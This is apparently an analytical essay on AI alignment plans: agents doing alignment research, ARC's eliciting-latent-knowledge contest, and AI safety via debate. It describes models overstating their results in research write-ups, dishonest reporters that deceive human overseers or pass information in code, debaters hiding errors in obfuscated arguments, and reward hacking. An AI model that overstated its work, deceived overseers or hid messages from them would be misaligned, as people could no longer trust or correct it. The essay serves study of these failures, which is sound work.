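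By late 2026 there was some direct evidence about AI agents as researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was highest for monitoring training runs, at 79%, and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

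These figures support Leike's confidence that language models would become useful for research. One reply to the 2022 challenge said that using them to advance alignment research was "not going to work", because they were bad at mathematics and long chains of reasoning. That was a fair description of models at the time, but a model has since written the 180 million lines of software proofs that Anthropic published.

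The figures are much weaker evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and an agent that can tell when a training run has crashed may be no good at telling whether a model is honest. A success rate of 46% is also useful only if somebody can recognise the failures. Suppose reviewers accept all the good work and catch 90% of the failures. Out of 100 tasks, they accept 46 good results and about 5 bad ones, so roughly a tenth of the accepted work is bad. If they catch only half of the failures, they accept 27 bad results, which is more than a third of the accepted work. OpenAI's plan depends on the share of failures that reviewers catch, which the success rate does not measure.

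*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more relevant experiment. The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human technique.

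The overstatement is the kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues warned about, and it happened without any sign of scheming. Epoch AI caught it because the result was a number that people could measure for themselves. This supports OpenAI's premise, but on a task that was easy to check. Nobody has shown that reviewers would catch a similar exaggeration in a paper about whether a model can be trusted. As a first test, reviewers could read the agents' write-ups from Epoch AI's material without seeing the scores, alongside human write-ups of equally weak results, and estimate how large each gain was.

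A smaller study used questions that were harder to mark. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that tried to answer two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Again the reviewers were able to judge the work, but they had already done the research themselves. Under OpenAI's plan, people would eventually have to judge work that nobody had done before.

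These results will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the relevant skills were also becoming harder to measure. That is a problem for both sides, since both need such measurements to tell when AI has become capable enough to be useful, or too dangerous to use.

Leike, who moved to Anthropic in 2024, has not declared the plan a success. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models are not really superhuman yet. He used the same phrase in his 2022 defence, warning that people who win on easy mode might still fail on hard mode.

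## Eliciting latent knowledge: a proposal that says what counts as an objection

OpenAI's critics had to guess at details that would decide whether their objections worked. A year earlier, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, had told critics what they would have to show to defeat its proposal. The proposal, published in December 2021, concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it knows.

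### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in an automated vault. The vault has a camera and too many moving parts for its owner to operate them all, so an AI system operates them. One component, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos they would like.

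Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look excellent. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the camera will show a false picture, but nobody can see that from the video.

ARC wants to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is to reward correct answers in cases so simple that people know what happened, and to hope that it stays honest in harder cases. But two very different reporters would do well in that training:

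- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** looks at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

Call the predictor's internal state z, the predicted video v and the actions a. The translator's answer T depends on z, and the simulator's answer H depends only on v and a. In every training case people can tell what happened, so

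T(z) = H(v, a)

and the two reporters get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. The translator then answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training data make matters worse, because the simulator copies them. If people mislabel 5 videos out of 1,000, a perfect simulator scores 1,000 and an honest translator scores 995.

### What the breaker has to show

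ARC's researchers test training methods by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. The builder can ask for more detail, then argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would produce the honest reporter in it. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another counterexample, and if not, the builder has to propose another method.

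The breaker has to specify how the predictor reasons and how people do. ARC usually supposes that both use a Bayes net, a network of linked variables (such as whether the diamond is in the room, or the voltage on a wire) from which one can calculate how probable each value is, given the others. The breaker must then establish three things about the bad answer:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would use the words in almost any situation.
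- The answer is clearly wrong. The question should concern something concrete, like the location of the diamond, and the case should not be borderline.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

The breaker does not have to show that such a world is likely. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real model will reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they require a method to work if a model does, "regardless of how likely that is". The breaker also does not have to prove that training would find the human simulator, only that nothing in the method favours the translator. This puts a heavy burden of proof on the builder, whose method must also use only a little more computation than training the same system without it.

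A breaker can still lose by describing an impossible world. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recalls imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. He then realised that this could not work if the computer running the simulation was part of what it had to simulate. He repaired the story by supposing that the AI reasons more loosely about some things, but still in terms unfamiliar to people. The repair is fair, though Popper might have called it an ad hoc rescue, because Christiano was claiming only that a failure was possible, and one consistent story is enough to show that. If he had been forecasting the failure, each added assumption would have made the forecast less likely to come true.

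### A round in full

In the vault example, the breaker objects to the obvious training method by describing the human simulator. The builder can check this objection by looking for a training case in which the two reporters give different answers, but there are none because people have labelled only cases they understand.

The builder therefore tries to create some. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and supplies the labels, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If observers pick three weaknesses at random, 97% of them will miss number 9. A reporter that imitates an observer will usually say that the diamond is safe when the operator has labelled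 it gone, and training will penalise it. The direct translator gets the case right, so the builder has dealt with the first counterexample.

The breaker now describes a better simulator, which still uses only what people know but checks for all 100 weaknesses, so it catches number 9. This simulator goes wrong in training only when the operator's trick has fooled the predictor too, and then the translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again get the same score. Later, the vault's AI finds a 101st weakness, which depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows, and only the translator reports the tampering.

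Both sides can check this counterexample as well. To defeat it, the builder needs a trick that a human operator could devise and the predictor would recognise, but the improved simulator would miss. Such a trick is hard to find because the operator's tricks all come from human knowledge, and the simulator uses as much of that knowledge as it can. The builder might object that perfect reasoning from everything people know would take an impossible amount of computation. ARC anticipated this objection, so its simulator does only as well as the available computation allows.

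The builder's next idea is to extend what people know, using AI assistants that do scientific research and explain the results. The breaker responds with a world in which ordinary training discovers facts at lower cost than any research people could follow. ARC's example is protein folding, where a system that explains why a protein takes its shape might cost far more to train than one that only predicts the shape. This counterexample depends on the cost limit, so a builder who would accept a higher cost can reject it, and both sides then know they disagree about cost.

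ARC's researchers wrote both parts, as Soares did in his imaginary dialogues. But readers who think the builder gave up too early can supply the missing move and see whether it works, and ARC paid people to try this in 2022.

### 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. To win at least $5,000, an entrant needed a training method that handled every counterexample ARC had described, so that the breaker would have to assume something new. The method did not have to solve the whole problem. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. It also listed the awkward features of its counterexamples so entrants could test their methods before submitting them.

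According to its results post, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in January and February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them, in families that covered about 90% of the entries. These are some of the families:

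| Training method | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that would help to predict what people believe | The simulator contains a model of a person | The simulator is so scrambled that nobody can extract that model |
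| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | True information is useful | The reporter passes on information in code |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | The simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes too quick to see | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Staying honest takes a smaller change than becoming dishonest | A stronger predictor starts to reason in a completely new way |

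The coded answers led to another round of fixes and counterexamples. A reporter could encode a message in its choice of words, whether or not its answers were true. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to different questions to agree. ARC then imagined a reporter that encoded its message in answers about things the video doesn't settle, such as events on the far side of the moon, where invented answers would contradict nothing.

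ARC thought a reporter could nearly always use the wording trick, so a proposal it defeated earned only an honourable mention. The moon trick needed what ARC called a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and proposals that forced ARC to make this assumption won prizes. ARC was in effect scoring each proposal by how much a critic had to assume to defeat it. People judging other plans could do the same, even when they have no idea how likely the assumptions are.

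ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches and was surprised by how similar the entries were. But the entrants all started from the same report, so the similarity is only weak evidence that few methods were left to find.

The judges admitted to fuzzy decisions and slightly inconsistent standards, and said they had no time to correct their mistakes. One entrant disputed the counterexample that ARC had applied to a proposal. The proposal was to train a model that takes a question Q and a possible answer A and predicts the predictor's internal state z. To answer a question, one would compare the possible answers using Bayes' rule:

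P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

In the entrant's proposal, the best answer is the one that is plausible to begin with and makes the actual state probable. Someone from ARC admitted misremembering the proposal, wrote out a five-step interpretation of it, and explained how those steps could produce a model that filled in most of the state at random. The steps let the entrant see that ARC had assumed training would score the model on how well it matched human answers. The entrant meant to score it on predicting the state itself, where random guesses would do terribly. ARC replied that other missing details still mattered. The exchange did not show whether the proposal worked, but ARC's objection was precise enough for the entrant to find the misreading behind it.

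### Possible failures and likely ones

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Suppose one training method would fail in 2% of the ways AI might plausibly develop, and another would fail in 90%. The game rejects both because each has a counterexample, but a developer who has to choose a method next year needs to know which one fails in fewer cases.

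A reader of the contest results made this complaint more specific. Many different reporters fit the same training data, so something else has to favour the honest one. That might be a regularity in the models people actually build, but a method that has to work for every conceivable model cannot rely on such a regularity. The reader therefore thought ARC was ruling out the most promising directions.

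Christiano had answered a similar complaint in *My research methodology*. He expects real models to contain some simple reasoning alongside messier kinds, so a method that fails on a simple reasoner will probably fail on a real one too. He had also seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. This is a good answer to people who find Bayes nets unrealistic, but a weaker one to the contest reader, who could accept that complexity doesn't help and still think that real models share some helpful structure.

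ARC also assumes the worst because researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and because they may get little warning before a method that works on today's models fails on much more capable ones. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris warned that people often confuse the different reasons for this assumption. The reason affects what a counterexample implies. If ARC assumes the worst mainly to work quickly, a method it rejects may still be the best one available. If the concern is that a single failure could be catastrophic, even an unlikely counterexample is a serious warning.

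Christiano and colleagues expected a best practical attempt at the problem to use many of the methods they rejected. A critic who cites one of their counterexamples as proof that a method will fail needs further evidence, which ARC never tried to supply.

### Objections without a counterexample

Christiano accepts that when a builder's method survives, this shows only that the breaker couldn't find a flaw in it. At most, he hopes theory will produce some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw. Even then, experiments might reveal failures that nobody had imagined, as they did for a method called debate. The 2021 report also concentrated on translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones, and mostly left aside predictors that develop their own goals or learning processes. It leaves open whether the part it studied was 50% or 5% of the remaining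 difficulty.

In this game, someone who suspects a flaw but cannot describe a world where it occurs cannot object to the proposal. Christiano's complaint that Soares's sharp left turn was too vague reflects the same standard. The rule excludes a lot of empty pessimism, but it also excludes some early suspicions that later turn out to be right.

It would also have excluded one of the best criticisms the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has received. In 2024 ARC published a diagram of its research in which almost everything depended on "heuristic explanations", which are mathematical explanations of a neural network's behavior that are less strict than proofs. A commenter liked the work but saw no evidence that everything else should rest on this idea. The commenter compared it to Stephen Wolfram's belief that all of physics can be built on cellular automata, which are simple programs that update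 a grid of cells and can be interesting without being the basis of physics.

The commenter objected that ARC had not supported a claim. One can check this against what ARC wrote, even though the commenter described no world in which ARC's methods fail. The ARC researcher who replied called the objection probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and did not claim to have fully rebutted it. The researcher also conceded that ARC had spent too much effort on very specific requirements for such explanations.

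### The problem in 2025 and 2026

ARC's researchers had hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress or understand why the problem was hard. In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. After the contest, Mark Xu thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of solving the entire problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not found a solution, and its approach has changed several times. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, describes a search for cases in which the model expects to see the diamond for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera. By 2024 ARC had dropped most of the approaches in the original report, though it still considered ELK one of its two central problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher there, describes anomaly detection as optional and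 mostly on hold. It also says that nobody has managed to state the hope behind the method as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, which leaves a breaker with little to attack for now.

ARC now works mainly on what it calls the matching sampling principle. People usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC conjectures that, for random models of any given design, some method of analysing the model's calculations can make these estimates at least as well as sampling. Its researchers have found a method that beats sampling for a simple kind of neural network. They hope eventually to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test.

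Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls its current work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers obsolete. If the bet is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance they will know within 6 to 12 months. That gives the current work a clearer test than ELK had. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

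Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) continued the work on ELK in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to define honesty and hidden facts mathematically. ARC had said from the start that it would value a case that defeated every method and undermined the belief that a solution should exist. An impossibility result applies only to training methods that fit its assumptions, so a builder can check whether a new method falls outside them.

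*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models often have relevant knowledge that they do not reliably express. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then having it answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. ARC considered a closely related method in 2022. ARC's counterexample was a model that learns how each training evaluator behaves, then behaves badly when told to expect an evaluator that training could never have included. Real models may not do this, but researchers could test for it. They could train a model on weak and medium evaluators, tell it to expect a much better one, and ask it questions that the training evaluators get wrong but the researchers can answer.

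## AI safety via debate: an objection found by experiment and the replies to it

ARC's breaker can defeat a method by describing a world that nobody has observed. The most damaging objection to debate, a plan Christiano had earlier helped to propose, instead emerged when people tried it. Researchers have since stated that objection mathematically and redesigned the plan twice to address it.

### Two AIs and a judge

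In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems see a question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner based on which of them said the most true and useful things.

The plan depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the other's weakest point, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything about both places. A short exchange can therefore stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments.

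Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, to see how far debate could go in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. If an AI gives it answers, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as what the factors of a large number are, since it can multiply them. With two debaters, it can settle a far larger class of questions, called PSPACE, which includes how to play perfectly in any board game of limited length.

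For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split the range, and claims 15 primes below 50 and 11 above. Bob knows there are only 10 above 50, so he picks that half, and she has to split it again. After at most seven splits, Alice is claiming that a particular number is prime when it isn't, and the judge can check that. For the primes below a trillion, the same procedure takes about 40 splits.

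But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and nobody knows a fast way to count the primes in a very large range. The proof avoids this problem by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues said the result was only an analogy, and experiments would have to show whether debate works with real people and real AI systems. They also asked whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw".

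The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" could not settle that. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, which an honest player and a lying one took turns choosing. The program identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and there was no chain of reasoning in which to hide a mistake.

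### What the human debaters found

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 to find debate rules that would let people get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) reported further results in 2020. People played both the debaters and the judge, and the debaters argued about physics problems. To qualify, judges had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but did not know the subject well.

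The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
| --- | --- |
| Give evasive answers and steer away from the weak point | Debaters state explicit claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that add up to a misleading impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
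| Say something ambiguous and choose the meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made |
| Keep returning to the same question | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |

(Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.)

None of these rules stopped another tactic, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

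Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments, which is easiest to follow in pure logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong and nobody knows which. She can defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, exactly one of them false.

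Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play takes too much computation. The experiments added evidence that people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and make it hard to distinguish from honest argument. That evidence is suggestive but thin. Barnes and Christiano published sample arguments but no win rates, and when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the answer was "Not systematically".

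### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which have to be right, and one is wrong. The judge has time to check five. If Bob knows which step is wrong, he can point to it, and the judge needs to check only that one. If he doesn't, the judge will miss the error and accept the argument 95% of the time.

An honest argument of the same length passes the five checks every time. A judge who began by thinking the two cases equally likely, and then finds nothing wrong in five steps, should put the probability that the argument is sound at

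1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. To become 95% confident, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, and would then not need the debaters.

The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since some honest arguments are long too. Two of the honest physics arguments Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

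A long argument can still be checked if it survives a few mistakes. If it would fail only with 30 wrong steps, five random checks would find at least one of them about 84% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument if it was short enough to search or would fail only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument supporting them.

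### What the objection tells a planner

Nobody disputed that Barnes and Christiano had described debate correctly. Christiano had co-written the plan, and Irving had commented on their draft. Barnes and Christiano had also fixed the plan's smaller problems before reporting the one they couldn't fix.

The objection is also unusually precise. It names the assumption that fails, which is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, Barnes and Christiano said, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters' own computing power is enough to verify. And they listed the conditions under which an obfuscated argument works:

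- A small number of wrong steps is enough to ruin the argument.
- The argument is too long for anyone to find those steps by checking at random.
- Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.
- The honest debater cannot convince the judge that the other side would have found an error if there were one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the last condition with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could deny this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims is false, but knowing which would be a large step toward factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring. A physics expert may have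 no such clear explanation, and may distrust an argument only because, after many similar problems, its approach feels messy.

A planner can try to remove any of the four conditions. Barnes and Christiano had said that successful rules should favour the correct answer whenever the AI can find it efficiently, with a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation. Rules that reject every long argument would stop the liar but wouldn't meet this standard.

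### Writing the argument out in full

A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that each debater write out a complete argument in advance, so the opponent could quote any unsupported sentence. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed a mathematical version of debate with much the same strength and weakness. They wanted the honest debater to need little more computation than solving the problem requires, and the number of human judgements to stay fixed however hard the problem was. To train an AI that drafts contracts, for example, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length. They proved this possible in several settings, including one where the judges' answers vary at random, and checked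 the main theorem for that setting with the proof assistant Lean.

In the example with 100 steps, Alice now has to spell out every step in terms a person could judge. Bob can check all of them himself and show the judge the wrong one, but Alice may have far too much to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's reasoning can be short in its own terms but far too long when written in human terms. If n steps of its reasoning took n³ steps to spell out, 1,000 steps would become a billion. The 2023 protocol therefore answers the objection only for arguments that the debaters can write out.

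### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to letting the debaters explore only a small part of a long argument, but they gave Bob a different job. He no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
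4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

Alice gains points if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it was wrong in the other. She can also gain points in earlier rounds if Bob's estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with his estimate for the claim they support.

Take the argument with one wrong step in 100, and let Alice divide it into ten groups of ten. Bob is sure that exactly one group contains the error but has no idea which, so he gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group and divides it into its ten steps, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance. These estimates fit together, so on average Alice earns nothing before the last round. She doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points in the 99% of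 cases where the step is correct and loses 0.99 points in the rest:

(0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.99) = 0

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

Now suppose that Alice's 100 steps are all correct, and that a dishonest Bob pretends there is an error and gives the same estimates. Alice can safely say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01 points. Bob therefore loses almost nothing by denying a true conclusion, and trainers would need many debates to notice that honesty scores better than lying.

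The theorem therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. A number ρ measures this:

error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

If Alice needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because Bob can be 1% off on each and 10% off on the conclusion. If any six of the ten would be enough, her argument fails only when at least five are false, and ρ falls to 2.

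For an argument with d levels, the theorem gives two guarantees. An honest Alice can be sure of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on nearly all questions. If she answers correctly only a fraction p of the time, a good enough Bob can hold her average to

p / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small number that Bob can shrink by using more computation. So Alice does best by being right. The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

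- **Stability.** The honest argument has a known ρ. Only the first guarantee needs this, so an unstable argument can cost an honest Alice her reward but does not help a liar.
- **Knowledge.** Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her honest argument.
- **Similar abilities.** Bob can draw on whatever Alice knows, as he could if both were copies of one model. Irving accepted in discussion that a much stronger Alice could hide things from him.
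- **Few subclaims at a time.** The limit on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. With ten, it includes a factor of at least 2²⁰, or about a million.

The second guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. It establishes only that a good Bob exists. The proof builds him with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step needs the true answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob.

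### What the theorem leaves unsolved

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought the word "avoiding" in the paper's title "a bit misleading" and did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes had always thought the difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated would be enough to stop a dishonest debater. The 2025 protocol is more refined than that, but an honest debater with a long and fragile argument still does badly.

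Irving agreed with Barnes. Their exchange took only a few messages, probably because the requirements for a repair were clear from the 2020 post and the theorem's assumptions were stated exactly. Both saw that the new protocol had dealt with the half of the problem that involves dishonesty. The remaining difficulty is finding stable arguments for true conclusions.

The original theorem required ρ to be below 1, which, as Barnes pointed out, excludes any argument whose steps must all be correct. In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error that three new co-authors had found in the theorem. It also allowed larger values of ρ, but trainers then need roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of levels in the argument, before they see a useful difference between honesty and lying. Suppose an argument has six levels with ten subclaims each, which makes a million simple claims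 at the bottom. If six true subclaims out of ten are always enough, ρᵈ is 2⁶, or 64. If all ten must be true, it is 10⁶, or a million, which is no better than letting Bob choose at random where to look. The revision makes the remaining problem measurable, but it barely helps with the fragile arguments that Barnes and Christiano described.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by collecting independent evidence for each claim and taking a vote. A programmer might supply many overlapping tests, for example, so that no single test matters much. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, voting is no longer safe. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalize this problem, though its author doesn't work on debate and says no expert has checked the argument. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar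 worry about correlated tests in AI-written safety research.

Barnes saw two ways forward. One is to find that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, perhaps because the method for constructing them seldom works or because most things an AI knows have a short and stable argument. The other is to design rules that reveal whether the debaters would know which part of an argument was wrong, if any part was. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies protocols in which a single AI has to convince a checker that can consult human judgement. It cites obfuscated arguments as one of the limitations of debate.

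### Experiments with AI debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the prover-estimator protocol directly, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about passages often several thousand words long, and larger commercial models decided whether the final subclaims were true. They trained Bob's model after every round of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and Alice's after every fifth round to earn more reward.

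Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. The 1-billion-parameter Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, her reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that these failures are structural and not a result of scale. They list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and say larger systems might provide a better test. They also say they did not measure obfuscation. Their results are a warning that a theorem about ideal play does not make the play easy to learn. But the Bob they tested could not cope with ordinary arguments, so the results can't show whether a capable Bob could cope with an obfuscated one.

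Debate in general has done better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate, an effect earlier work had failed to find. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares debate with training a single model, in both cases using an AI judge's marks on mathematics problems with known answers. The single model's marks kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, but with debate both marks and accuracy rose.

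*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* gets a similar effect without any training. Choosing the best of ten attempts improved accuracy by 20 to 40%, although selection sometimes favoured attempts that exploited the judge's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI advises the judge without an opponent. Debate did better on coding, logic and mathematics problems as long as the judge was capable enough. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and the slightly weaker Opus 4.5 judged.

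These are good reasons to keep working on debate, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 85% while the debaters use only simple tricks. We can't predict from that result how accurate the judge will be once a debater learns to spread one error across a thousand steps. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the 2020 post had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted researchers to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin.

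AI debaters would make one of the missing tests fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a model use the 2020 recipe to write long arguments for false answers, then ask fresh copies of the same model to find the wrong step. If the copies usually succeed, obfuscation is less of a threat than Barnes and Christiano feared, at least for that kind of question. If they do no better than chance, researchers could mix in honest arguments of the same length and test whether any set of rules lets a judge tell the honest arguments from the dishonest ones.

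Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at Britain's AI Security Institute, suggested a way to test the other half of the problem, whether honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge can't see, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step won't tell the judge which proof is the book's. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

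## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: how much weight untested arguments deserve

People discovered the main objection to debate by playing the game, and anyone who doubts it can test it the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that hasn't been tested like this, because it concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which nobody has built. They argue that if somebody builds it with anything like today's methods, it will have goals its makers did not choose, and pursuing those goals will kill everyone as a side effect, without malice, as construction work kills ants.

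The book is a warning to the public, but it also critiques alignment plans, because Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why none of the developers' plans would prevent the disaster.

### The case against the developers' plans

Yudkowsky and Soares say more about three of these plans in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the book's website.

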